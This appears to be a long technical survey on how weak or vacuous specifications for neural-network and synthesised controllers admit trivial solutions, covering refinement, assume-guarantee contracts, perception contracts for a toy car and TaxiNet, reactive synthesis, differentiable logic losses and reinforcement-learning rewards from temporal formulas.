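The characteriser shares most of its layers with the network it helps to verify, so shared errors are more likely than with a separate specification network. If the early layers blur a bend in the rain, both will miss it. But sharing layers also means that a characteriser can help show what information the network discards. When Cheng and colleagues tried to train one to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They explain that a network tends to discard information that its output doesn't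 need. If the late layers contain no trace of adjacent traffic, the steering cannot depend on it, which is worth knowing before writing a specification that requires it to. A failed characteriser doesn't prove that the information is absent, though, because a better one might have found it.

### Rules taken from older algorithms

Some neural networks replace programs that people have trusted for years. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) use the older programs' recorded decisions to generate specifications automatically. They tested their method, SpecTRA, on networks that choose the quality of streamed video and on networks that control how fast a computer sends data. SpecTRA does not apply to images, but the paper states its criteria for a specification more explicitly than most work on perception does.

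SpecTRA divides the possible inputs into small boxes and keeps those with enough decisions from two older reference algorithms. It then groups neighbouring boxes in which the reference algorithms made similar decisions, and turns each group into a rule that if every input lies within certain limits, the output must be one of a given set. The table lists the requirements for the rules.

| Demand | Meaning | What it prevents |
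|---|---|---|
| Non-trivial outputs | In the situations used, the references between them avoid at least one possible output | Rules that allow everything |
| Representation | Each rule covers at least a set share of those situations | Rules about rare corner cases |
| Coverage | The rules together cover at least a set share of them | Large gaps |
| Low volume | The limits enclose as little else as possible | Rules about situations nobody observed |
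| Few outputs | Each rule allows at most a set number of outputs | Loose rules |

Chaudhary and colleagues also measure support, the share of recorded decisions to which at least one rule applies, and confidence, the share of those decisions that obey every applicable rule. On unseen recordings of one video algorithm, SpecTRA's rules had a support of 96% and a confidence of 100%. Earlier handwritten rules had a support of 1%. The specifications for these applications in the 2023 verification competition had a support of 0%, because their preconditions held for none of the references' recorded decisions. A proof of such a specification is not strictly vacuous, since some input satisfies the precondition, but it may never matter in use.

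Support was much lower for the neural video controllers, at 13% to 26% on the test recordings. The rules did not cover most of the situations the networks encountered, so a verifier could prove every rule and still leave most of a network's decisions unconstrained.

The demands also omit the constant-function test. One published rule requires the controller to choose 300 or 750 kilobits per second when the video buffer is nearly empty and downloads are slow. Another allows any choice except 300 when the buffer is fuller. A controller that always chooses 750 obeys both. The demands on outputs apply to each rule separately, so they cannot exclude an output that all the rules allow. An author could also require that no output be allowed by every rule, but this would be a mistake if some output really is acceptable everywhere.

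Chaudhary and colleagues offer their rules as guidance, because the reference algorithms have faults that a network should be free to correct. They compare these algorithms to human perception in image classification. For pedestrians, then, the recorded decisions would be people's labels and the input limits would have to apply to pixels, so the specification would again cover small regions around labelled images. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications from data without any reference algorithm, and it too includes measures of their quality.

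### Images generated from physical states

A different approach is to keep the requirement in metres and supply the missing embedding function. A generative model g takes a physical state, such as the distance to an obstacle, together with some further numbers z that describe conditions such as lighting, and produces an image. Suppose the toy car sees the obstacle only through a camera. Its speed band becomes

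0.8√(10d) ≤ f(g(d, z)) ≤ √(10d), for all d from 10 to 90 and all allowed z.

The precondition is a formula again, and no constant speed passes. Everything that was hard to define is now inside g.

Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce varied images from random numbers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that these numbers have no direct physical meaning, so it is unclear which weather or lighting a proof over a range of them covers. Other researchers have used models that produce exactly one image for each state, but proofs based on these models cover no variation in conditions. Akinwande and colleagues train a model in which each number in the input z is a physical quantity with a known range. It reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than GANs with up to 130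 times as many parameters.

This is an input–outcome specification because it states what the car must achieve over time. Every run must reach a goal state and never enter an unsafe state. A car that does nothing therefore fails unless it starts in a goal state. The verification procedure divides the starting states into cells. For each cell, it first searches for a run that violates the specification and then tries to prove that none exists.

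On an emergency-braking benchmark with greyscale images from a GAN, the best earlier verifier left 38% of the starting states undecided, and the paper's procedure left none. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, the procedure decided over 80% using the paper's own model. These figures include cells of starting states where the procedure found an unsafe run, so they measure how often it produced a result, not how often the car was safe.

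A proof of this kind covers only the images that g can produce. If g never generates a pedestrian in dark clothing, the specification doesn't require the car to brake for one. The new model's images vary only with the state and a few physical quantities, while real photographs also contain sensor noise, so hardly any will match a generated image pixel for pixel. Requiring the network to tolerate small changes around each generated image would help, but only if real photographs lie that close. Akinwande and colleagues say that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. They trained and tested the model on images from a simulator, so its accuracy on unseen frames measures how well it imitates the simulator, not how well the simulator matches a real camera.

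Counterexamples depend less on that match, because an engineer can try to recreate the failure with a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in world models carried over to real systems. Nobody can confirm a proof that way, because it would mean checking every image the camera might take.

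## Refinement and contracts

A car maker's requirements concern how the car moves, but the supplier that trains the camera network needs a requirement on the network's output, which has to be derived from the car maker's requirements. If the original requirement is so weak that a parked car meets it, a broken camera may meet the derived one. Two ideas from software engineering make such derivations precise. Refinement replaces a specification with a stricter or more detailed one, and a contract divides responsibility between a component and its surroundings.

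### Making a specification stricter

A specification S′ refines a specification S if

1. S′ covers every input that S covers, and
2. S′(x) ⊆ S(x) for each of those inputs x.

The new specification S′ must apply to every input that S applies to, and it must not allow any new outputs for those inputs. Any component that meets S′ therefore meets S. For example, the toy car's speed band refines its stopping condition because the car can stop in time from every speed in the band. Limiting the speed band to dry roads would not be a refinement, because the specification would then allow any output on wet roads.

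Meyer's *Theory of Programs* (2015) gives a similar set-based definition and treats programs and specifications as the same kind of object. Meyer remarks that an assignment is an implementation to an application programmer and a specification to a compiler writer. Likewise, a trained network can be treated as a specification that allows exactly one output, f(x), for each input x, and it meets S exactly when it refines S.

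Event-B, a method for developing models in small proved steps, has a rule that looks similar but works in the opposite direction. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes the rule in a case study. An Event-B model consists of events, each with a guard, a condition that must be true before the event can happen. A refined event must have a stronger guard, so it can happen in fewer situations. A modeller could strengthen every guard to "false", and the resulting model would pass this check and preserve every invariant because it would never do anything. To rule out such a model, the modeller has to prove separately that at least one event can happen in every state.

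Steps like these can lead from a vehicle's requirements to a requirement on its network. The network comes from training, so a verifier or tests must still check that it meets that requirement.

### Abort and miracle

The refinement calculus is a set of laws for turning specifications into programs step by step. Ralph-Johan Back, Carroll Morgan and others developed it from Edsger Dijkstra's work. In Morgan's notation, the stopping condition is

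v : [10 ≤ d ≤ 90, v² ≤ 10d].

The brackets hold the precondition and the postcondition. The program may change only the variables listed before the brackets, as *Unifying Semantic Foundations for Automated Verification Tools in Isabelle/UTP* (2019) explains. Without that restriction, a program could overwrite the stored distance with 90 and then set any speed up to 30 m/s.

The calculus has two extreme specifications, which *Angelic Processes* (2015) defines formally. Abort requires nothing, so a program that meets it may run forever. Miracle requires a program to establish "false", which no program can do. For a learned component, which always returns some output, abort allows every output for every input and miracle allows none. Every specification refines abort, and miracle refines every specification because the empty set is a subset of every set of allowed outputs.

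Someone who checked only for refinement could therefore replace any requirement with an impossible one. Dijkstra excluded such programs by his law of the excluded miracle. Later versions of the calculus allow miracles in calculations and add feasibility as a separate condition, which miracles fail. Meyer calls a feasible refinement an implementation and proves that any specification with an implementation is feasible. An author who has refined a specification many times thus needs to check only the last version for feasibility, because refining an infeasible specification cannot make it feasible.

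A specification can also be miraculous for only some inputs. For example, adding a minimum speed of 15 m/s to the stopping condition is a formally correct refinement but is infeasible at short distances.

### What refinement preserves

If no constant function meets S, then no constant function meets any refinement S′ of S, because any function that meets S′ also meets S. The same argument applies to any other trivial implementation that the top-level specification excludes, such as a parked car or a network that uses only one of its five inputs.

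The reverse does not hold, because a refinement of a specification that admits constants may still admit them. The following three specifications are all feasible, and all refine the toy car's stopping condition, which admits constant speeds up to 10 m/s.

| Refinement | Purpose | Constant speeds that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ v and v² ≤ 8d | Allow for worn tyres that brake at only 4 m/s² | 0 to 8.9 m/s |
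| v = 0 | None | 0 only |
| 0.8√(10d) ≤ v ≤ √(10d) | Keep the car moving | None |

The second refinement excludes every useful controller but still allows the parked car. A tool that checks refinement and feasibility would accept both this refinement and the third. An author who wants a useful component must therefore require usefulness in the top-level specification or add that requirement at a later step.

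### Contracts

A contract is a pair of an assumption A about a component's environment and a guarantee G that the component owes when the assumption holds. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014), in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*, treat A, G and the component M as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one possible history of all the variables involved. M implements the contract if

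A ∩ M ⊆ G,

so the component's behaviour must satisfy the guarantee wherever the assumption holds. One contract refines another if it accepts at least the same environments and no new implementations, which matches refinement on admissible sets. The main benefit is that suppliers can work independently. If two contracts are compatible and each supplier refines its own, the combined system still refines the original combination.

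Antecedent failure occurs in a contract when no behaviour satisfies the assumption A. A ∩ M is then empty for every component M, so every component implements the contract, however demanding its guarantee. Suppose a camera supplier guarantees perfect distance estimates on the assumption that the sun is up and the headlights are on, but the car's software switches the headlights on only after dark. Even a camera with a covered lens would satisfy this contract, because the assumption never holds in that car.

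Benveniste and colleagues therefore define two checks. A contract is consistent if it has at least one implementation and compatible if it has at least one environment. The camera contract fails the second check for this car. Tools that treat a contract only as the implication "if A, then G" do not detect this failure. In contract-based design, whoever assembles the system must also show that the environment satisfies A, which is impossible when A is empty. A component that influences its environment may also avoid having to meet its guarantee by making the assumption false. Neither check excludes trivial implementations. For example, a contract that assumes a dry road and guarantees v² ≤ 10d passes both checks, but a parked car implements it.

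### Suppliers who refine too far

Yu, Incer and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) found in *Contract Replaceability for Ensuring Independent Design using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that miracles can enter contracts through correct refinement. In their example, a system must return y = 4x for every x ≥ 2. One supplier builds a part that computes z = 2x for x ≥ 0, and another builds a part that computes y = 2z for z ≥ 1. The first supplier then refines its contract, weakening the assumption to x ≥ −5 and changing the guarantee to z = 2x and x < 1.

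The new contract passes the refinement check because the assumption has grown and the guarantee has shrunk. But x is an input, which the supplier does not control. For the values of x that the system will receive, 2 and above, the new contract allows no behaviour. Yu and colleagues call any implementation of such a contract vacuous, meaning that it has no behaviour in its intended environment.

One possible remedy is to require at every step that at least one behaviour satisfies both the old assumption and the new guarantee. Yu and colleagues show that this fails over several steps. Their first contract requires y = 2x for x ≥ 0. The second accepts x ≥ −2 but produces outputs only for x ≤ 4, and the third accepts x ≥ −4 but produces outputs only for x ≤ −1. Each step meets the requirement, but no behaviour satisfies both the first contract's assumption and the third's guarantee.

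Their own remedy is receptiveness, which requires at least one permitted behaviour for every input that the assumption allows. This is the same as the feasibility condition, and it still holds after any number of refinement steps. It also helps locate faults, because if a supplier receives a contract that is not receptive, someone earlier in the chain made the mistake.

Receptiveness is enough when each part feeds only later parts, but it may not be enough when two parts feed each other. In a third example, one part's contract requires b = y + 1 and the other's requires y = b + 1. Both contracts are receptive, but together they require y = y + 2, which no number satisfies. A car's control loop usually avoids this contradiction because the car's current speed affects only later distances. Yu and colleagues left the general case to future work.

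### A perception contract for the car

Suppose the toy car no longer knows its distance d from the obstacle. A camera network estimates it as d̂, and a conventional controller sets the speed to

v = √(8d̂).

The car can stop in time if v² ≤ 10d. Substituting the controller's formula gives 8d̂ ≤ 10d, so the network must satisfy

d̂ ≤ 1.25d.

The network may overestimate the distance by up to a quarter and underestimate it by any amount, so any constant estimate from 0 to 12.5 metres passes. The requirement on the network therefore inherits the weakness of the car's safety requirement. If the network always reports 12.5 metres, the car always drives at 10 m/s, the fastest constant speed that meets the stopping condition.

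The speed band also requires v ≥ 0.8√(10d), or v² ≥ 6.4d. This adds the condition 8d̂ ≥ 6.4d, and the full perception contract becomes

0.8d ≤ d̂ ≤ 1.25d.

No constant estimate satisfies this contract, because it would have to be at most 12.5 metres when the obstacle is 10 metres away and at least 72 metres when it is 90 metres away. The network must output at least five different estimates, just as staying within the speed band requires at least five different speeds. The derivation is exact, so a network meets the contract if and only if the car stays within the speed band.

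The contract depends on the controller as well as on the system requirement. With v = √(10d̂), the same speed band gives the contract 0.64d ≤ d̂ ≤ d. An engineer might prefer this controller for a camera that tends to underestimate distances.

A derived contract that is empty or impossible may point to a fault in the controller. For example, if the controller ignores the camera and always drives at 10 m/s, safety puts no condition on the estimate, so the camera's contract is abort. Under the speed band, no estimate could make this controller drive fast enough at distances above 15.6 metres, so the contract is miraculous there.

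### Requirements for a taxiing aircraft

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) carries out such a derivation for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. The network takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then chooses to turn left, turn right or go straight. An industrial partner supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

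The team modelled the controller and the aircraft but left out the camera and the network, so that the estimates of position and heading could be arbitrarily wrong. They divided both position and heading into left, centre and right, which gives nine possible estimates. After confirming that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct, they used an algorithm that works backwards from the unsafe states and forbids the estimates that lead to them. The result is the weakest assumption, which a network satisfies if and only if it keeps the modelled aircraft safe.

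They also computed a version of the assumption that refers to the estimates but not to the true positions. It had 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft, and took less than a tenth of a second to compute. With a finer division into 303 possible estimates, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

A network that ignores the camera can satisfy the weakest assumption. In the model, the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and nothing pushes it off course. If the network always reports "centre, straight", the controller never steers and the aircraft rolls safely along the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention this case when they explain the assumption.

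They also extracted simpler rules, each of which lists the estimates allowed for one true state.

| True state of the aircraft | Estimates allowed, out of 9 | What the controller must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | 9 | No restriction |
| Centre, pointing right | 6 | Turn right |
| Right of centre, pointing straight | 6 | Turn right |
| Right of centre, pointing right | 3 | Turn right or go straight |

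The rules for the left side mirror these. Both sets of rules together are stricter than the weakest assumption, because they apply even to states that the aircraft would not reach with a given network. They also exclude networks with constant output, since the aircraft must turn left in the last state and right in its mirror image.

But a network could satisfy all the rules with only two estimates. It could report "right of centre, pointing right" whenever the aircraft is right of centre or pointing right, and "left of centre, pointing left" otherwise. In the model, the aircraft would then weave forever between the centre line and the right-hand side of the taxiway.

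A system-level safety requirement can exclude constant components by itself if doing nothing is dangerous. In the cross-wind example of Daggitt and colleagues, the system requirement is that the car stays on the road, provided that the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. They derived the controller's requirement from this and proved in Agda that it is sufficient. No constant controller can meet the system requirement, because a steady wind would carry the car off the road. Adding gusts to the taxiway model would likewise exclude the network that always reports "centre, straight". What a derived requirement excludes therefore depends on both the safety property and the model of the environment.

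### Starting from what the network can do

The TaxiNet derivation does not use the network at all, so it cannot show whether a trained network will meet the result. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois also uses measurements of the network's behaviour. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a map M that gives a set of estimates M(x) for each true state x, subject to two conditions:

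- Conformance: the network's estimate lies in M(x) for every state and every environment considered.
- Correctness: the system is safe whenever it receives estimates from M(x).

For the toy car, M(d) is the range from 0.8d to 1.25d. Enlarging M makes conformance easier and correctness harder. Li and colleagues fit M to sampled estimates, using regression to find the centre of each set and then a radius that contains the desired share of the samples.

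If a fitted contract does not make the system safe, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions until it can prove safety or finds a counterexample. It was applied to a system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 metres away down to the runway, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates in a simulator. It found conditions under which each system is provably safe, given its contract. It also found counterexamples for the landing system. Low sun was among the conditions that could make vision-based control unsafe.

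Li and colleagues call this narrowing a refinement, but it does not meet the definition above because the new contract covers fewer situations. The remaining range of conditions matters as much as the proof, since the algorithm could in principle narrow the conditions to a single angle of the sun, and the proof would then apply to hardly any landings.

### Contracts that no network can meet

A common objection to derived contracts is that they may be stricter than any trained network can meet. Sometimes no possible network could meet the contract. The car's perception contract allows some estimate for every distance, but the network receives an image, not a distance. In thick fog, obstacles at 10 and 90 metres may produce the same grey image, and the estimate would then have to be both between 8 and 12.5 metres and between 72 and 112.5 metres. The contract's author therefore has to check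 feasibility for the inputs that the network receives. The contract's assumption could exclude fog, or the car could have another sensor.

In other cases, a better network might meet the contract, but the available one does not. Păsăreanu and colleagues' model of TaxiNet's errors, for example, implies that when the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the network reports exactly that state only 31% of the time. The derived rule accepts two other estimates, but the network still violates it about 26% of the time.

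One reply is to make the contract probabilistic. Li and colleagues estimate the share p of cases in which the network conforms. If a share p̂ of n random samples conform, then with probability at least 1 − δ

p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n).

About 34,500 samples are enough to reduce the gap to one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. The inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but the published algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. A careful user would therefore confirm the result on new ones.

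Even a high p can leave a substantial risk, because a landing uses many images. If each image conforms with probability 99% and the errors are independent, 100 images all conform only 37% of the time. Errors in successive images are usually related, so the true figure could be quite different.

A probabilistic contract can also readmit networks with constant output. An estimate of 72 metres satisfies the car's contract at every distance from 57.6 to 90 metres. If 95% of the sampled obstacles are in that range, a network that always reports 72 metres has a conformance of 95%. The car would drive at a constant 24 m/s and hit every obstacle that first appears less than 57.6 metres away. If the samples covered all distances from 10 to 90 metres evenly, the same network's conformance would be 40.5%.

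Another reply is to check the contract while the system runs. Since the true position is unknown during operation, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the assumption that constrains only the network's estimates as a monitor, which aborts the run when the network violates it. This preserves safety in their model. However, using error rates measured on 11,108 images, they found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. For some systems, no sequence of estimates can guarantee safety, so this assumption is empty.

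The controller can also allow for the network's errors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a perception contract to find which true states are consistent with the current observation, and acts on the riskiest of them. It tests conformance only on data, so the safety argument still depends on the samples. The toy car's controller already acts on the riskiest state. If the estimate is d̂ and the contract holds, the obstacle could be as close as 0.8d̂, and the highest safe speed for that distance is √(10 × 0.8d̂) = √(8d̂).

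The same method works with a less accurate network, but the car has to drive more slowly. If estimates may be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the controller must assume the obstacle is at half the estimated distance. It then guarantees only half the highest safe speed, although the contract still excludes a network that always reports the same distance. At a factor of 3, a network that always reports 30 metres satisfies the contract at every distance from 10 to 90 metres, and the car again drives at a constant 10 m/s.

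## Training and synthesis against a weak specification

A weak specification does more harm when it guides the construction of a component than when engineers use it to check a finished one. Verifying a useful component against a weak specification may establish little, but the component is still useful. An algorithm that searches for a component with only the specification to guide it may stop at the simplest one that passes, which is often trivial. This problem arises in synthesis from temporal logic formulas, in training neural networks on logical rules, and in reinforcement learning.

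### Assumptions that a system can break

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a system from a temporal formula. The tool treats the task as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system must satisfy the formula whatever inputs arrive. The formula usually has the form

Ass → Gua,

where Ass is the assumption and Gua the guarantee, as in a contract. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player.

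Their formal example concerns requests r and grants g:

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

Here p W q means that p stays true until q is true, or forever if q never is. The assumptions are that the environment keeps making requests forever and that it never repeats one before a grant. The guarantee is that the system issues a grant at the moment after each request. If the system never grants anything, the environment must either stop after its first request, which violates the first assumption, or ask again, which violates the second. The formula therefore holds in every run of a system that does nothing. The assumptions are reasonable, and the environment can satisfy both if the system grants each request promptly.

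Bloem and colleagues list four goals for a synthesised system, and ordinary synthesis achieves only the first, "Be Correct". The second, "Don't be Lazy", means fulfilling the guarantees as well as possible even when an assumption fails. Their example is a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. The specification requires the guarantees only if that assumption holds, so when too many planes arrive, the system may stop serving all of them. "Never Give Up" covers guarantees that no system can enforce against every environment. The flight control system might cope with far more than 100 planes unless they all signal an emergency together, so it should still try to serve them. "Cooperate" means allowing or helping the environment to fulfil the assumptions, which the system that never grants anything fails to do.

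GR(1), a popular restricted form of synthesis, partly solves the problem. It requires the system to keep its safety guarantees as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. (A safety property is one whose violation happens at a definite moment.) In the example, the system that never grants anything breaks its guarantee one moment after the first request, before the environment has broken any safety assumption, so GR(1) rules it out. But if the guarantee becomes G(r → F g), which only requires a grant eventually, the system never breaks it at any definite moment, so a system that never grants anything is allowed again.

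Bloem and colleagues also describe a check from earlier work that swaps the two roles and tests whether the environment could satisfy Ass whatever the system does. If it could, no system can win by forcing the environment to violate Ass. The example fails this check, so its author would learn of the problem. However, any other assumption that depends on reasonable behaviour from the system would also fail, and Bloem and colleagues call the condition rather strong. They conclude that every approach they surveyed falls short of at least one of the four goals.

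### Requiring a witness

A synthesised system can also satisfy its formula vacuously without affecting the environment. Consider an arbiter for two devices that must eventually grant every request and never grant both devices access at once. The smallest system that the synthesis tool PARTY found for this specification has two states and alternates between the two grants forever, ignoring the requests. A system that ignores its inputs needs few states, so a tool that searches for small systems is likely to find such a solution early.

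One remedy is to require evidence that the requests matter. An interesting witness is a run that violates one of the strengthened formulas from vacuity detection, such as a run in which grants to the first device eventually stop.

No LTL formula can require such a run, because an LTL formula must hold in all of a system's runs. Adding "grants to the first device eventually stop" to the specification would stop them even when requests continue. The requirement needs a logic that can combine "in every run" with "in some run":

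every run satisfies φ, and for each ψ some run violates φ[ψ ← ⊥].

Here ψ ranges over the basic propositions in φ, and ⊥ is the replacement for each that makes φ hardest to satisfy. Researchers extended PARTY to search for systems that meet this combined requirement. The user sets the number of states, and a constraint solver finds transitions and outputs such that all runs satisfy φ and the required witnesses exist.

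A single witness is weak evidence, since the system may ignore requests in all its other runs. The extended tool can therefore look for a less vacuous system, one that produces witnesses for every input sequence the previous system did and at least one more. For some formulas, a larger system can always add another witness, so the process never ends on its own and the user has to decide when to stop.

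In three experiments, the researchers took complete specifications of two-client arbiters, deleted some of the rules and ran the extended tool on what remained. The tool produced systems that satisfied the complete specifications, including the deleted rules, after three, four and one rounds. These results are encouraging, but the examples are small and the method does not guarantee such recovery. In one experiment, the deleted rules prohibited unnecessary grants, which made them well suited to recovery by a search for runs without unnecessary grants. That search could not have recovered a missing limit on how long a device may wait.

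### Turning a rule into a loss

Training a network adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. A differentiable logic translates a formula into a loss, so that training can also reduce violations of the formula. This loss is normally added to the ordinary loss computed from labelled data (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023, *Logic of Differentiable Logics*). Differentiable logics differ in how they translate connectives such as "and". DL2 adds the penalties for the two requirements, while fuzzy logics, which give statements truth values between 0 and 1, may multiply the truth values or take the smaller one.

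Take the rule "if a pedestrian is detected, brake". Let p be the network's confidence that there is a pedestrian and q its confidence that the car should brake. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) discusses a common translation of "if p then q", the Reichenbach implication:

I(p, q) = 1 − p + pq.

At p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 the rule's truth value is 0.28. Training raises it by following the slopes, which are

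∂I/∂p = q − 1 = −0.8 and ∂I/∂q = p = 0.9.

A small training step therefore lowers the network's confidence that a pedestrian is present almost as much as it raises the confidence in braking. The network can satisfy the specification by detecting fewer pedestrians.

If training changes p and q directly, in small steps, p² − (1 − q)² stays constant. It starts at 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17, so when q reaches 1, p has fallen to √0.17, or about 0.41. The car brakes, but the network now puts the probability of a pedestrian below one half. The 2020 paper gives a similar example with the rule that ravens are black, where training moves the confidences in "raven" and "black" from 0.6 and 0.5 to about 0.3 and 1.

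A less confident detector does worse. Starting from p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, p falls to 0 while q rises only to 0.61. In general, p falls to 0 whenever it starts below 1 − q. A real network's outputs share weights, so they won't follow these paths exactly, but training pushes them in the same directions.

Different translations often have similar effects on training. DL2 multiplies penalties for "or", so if the rule is written as "p is 0 or q is 1", its penalty is p(1 − q), which equals 1 − I. Semantic Loss penalises the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, which is −log I if the two outputs are independent. Both losses always fall as I rises, so training follows the same path with either one, but at different speeds.

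A rule can suppress the detector even when it already holds. On most images there is no pedestrian and no reason to brake, so p and q are both close to 0 and I is close to 1. The slope there is −1 in p and 0 in q, so if most of the training data look like this, the rule's main effect is to lower p. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) proposes passing the implication through an S-shaped function that flattens it in such corners. This weakens the push to lower p on images without pedestrians, but because the function is increasing, an image with a pedestrian still follows the path calculated above.

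*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) calls a loss for a rule p → q implication-biased if, whenever p is small, there is some q for which lowering p further increases the rule's truth value. It proves that a class of losses common in fuzzy systems has this bias. The definition is broad because a false antecedent makes an implication true. The loss faithfully translates the rule, but the rule leaves out half of what its author wanted, which is that the network should also detect pedestrians.

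### Learning to recognise a 6 without labels

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, tested whether networks take this shortcut. They removed the labels from all the 6s in the MNIST digits and instead gave the network the rule that if an image is a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognize 6s, or by no longer classifying upside-down 6s as 9s.

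Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the task with more methods. Most combine a network with a logic program, while Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic. The table shows results on the test images of a 6. In each pair, the left-hand figure should ideally be low and the right-hand figure high.

| Method | Li and colleagues: upside-down 6 not called 9 / 6 recognised | Takemura and Inoue: upside-down 6 not called 9 / 6 recognised |
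|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% |
| DL2 | 91.3% / 0.0% | Not tested |
| Semantic Loss | 97.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0% / 0.0% | 93.7% / 0.0% |
| NeurASP | Not tested | 98.8% / 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Not tested | 99.6% / 7.8% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 49.7% / 97.7% | 96.9% / 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | Not tested | 35.0% / 97.7% |
| Matrix method of Takemura and Inoue | Not tested | 77.7% / 92.3% |

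The network trained with DL2 satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the 6s but recognised none of them. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this change, because it was 89.3% with DL2 and 89.4% with no rule. Since about a tenth of the test images are 6s, the network must still have recognised nearly all the other digits, including upright 9s. It had learned to tell a real 9 from an upside-down 6, and used the difference to avoid the rule.

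Li and colleagues' remedy gives each side of "not P, or Q" its own weight, which training adjusts for each input. Once the weights settle, only the side closer to being true counts. For the pedestrian rule at p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, that side is braking, so training raises q and leaves p at 0.9. But at p = 0.7 the closer side is "no pedestrian", and training suppresses the detector again. In the digit task, an untrained class such as 6 starts with q close to 0, so the settled weights would put little emphasis on q. The method's success must therefore depend on what happens before the weights settle. That may be why it recognised 97.7% of the 6s in the original experiment and none in the repetition, where the networks trained on 10,000 samples for only five passes.

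Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success to a one-to-one match between network outputs and logical statements. They say this match makes correct classification the only way to satisfy the rule, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. The trained network failed to classify 77.7% of upside-down 6s as 9s, compared with 33.0% without the rule, so it learned both the concept and the shortcut. NeurASP has the same match but recognised no 6s, and Takemura and Inoue accept that the match alone is not enough. When they instead removed the labels of the 9s and tested on USPS, a different collection of digits, DeepStochLog and the matrix method each recognised fewer than 20% of the 9s.

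They also compared ways of translating "and" on a task where networks learn digits from the sums of pairs. Digit accuracy was 91.7% with multiplication and 82.9% with taking the smaller value, which sends the training signal only to the least true statement. This difference is small compared with those in the table. The sums cover all pairs of digits and leave little room for a shortcut, so the choice of translation mainly affects how well the network learns.

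With fewer sums, the specification is ambiguous. In another experiment, the only sums are 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. A network can satisfy them by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, or by reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Adding the sum 0+2 excludes both errors, but excluding wrong solutions doesn't ensure that training finds the right one, and several methods barely improved. NeurASP rose from 41% to 97% when its rules listed the digits in each sum, but when they contained only the arithmetic it stayed at 41%, the score of a network that gets every 0 and 1 right and everything else wrong. Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1% however many sums were added, the score of a network that labels every image 0.

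### Rewards for satisfying a formula

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying actions and receiving rewards. The reward can come from a temporal formula. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured how often policies trained this way satisfy their formulas vacuously. In the main experiment an agent crosses a frozen lake under the formula

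F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The agent must reach the goal, avoid the holes and, if it ever steps on an activation square, visit a reset square later. One eight-move route to the goal passes through both squares, and another of the same length avoids the activation square. Both routes satisfy the formula and earn the same reward.

Bacchiani detects the difference by applying the substitution from vacuity detection to single runs. Replacing "reset" with false turns the last clause into G ¬act. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs that still satisfy the modified formula. Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards and compared each policy with others that were about as successful.

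| Reward | Average difference in vacuity score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| For reaching the goal only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| At the end, if the run satisfies the formula | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| The same, plus rewards for progress towards satisfying it | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

The plain reward for satisfying the formula produced the most vacuous policies, with 44 of the 50 scoring above comparable ones. Bacchiani proves that both formula-based rewards have the same best policies, because the progress rewards cancel out over a whole run, so the difference between them must come from the learning process. Neither reward is higher for the route that exercises the clause.

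The effect depends on the environment. In a taxi task, all the learned policies avoided the situation that triggers a maintenance rule, whichever reward they were trained on, so their behaviour did not show whether they would carry out the maintenance. In a water-tank task, policies trained on the formula could not avoid switching modes, and the audited clauses always mattered. The choice of reward clearly changed the vacuity score only in the frozen lake, and all these environments are small enough to analyse exactly, so the results are little evidence of how common the effect is in larger systems.

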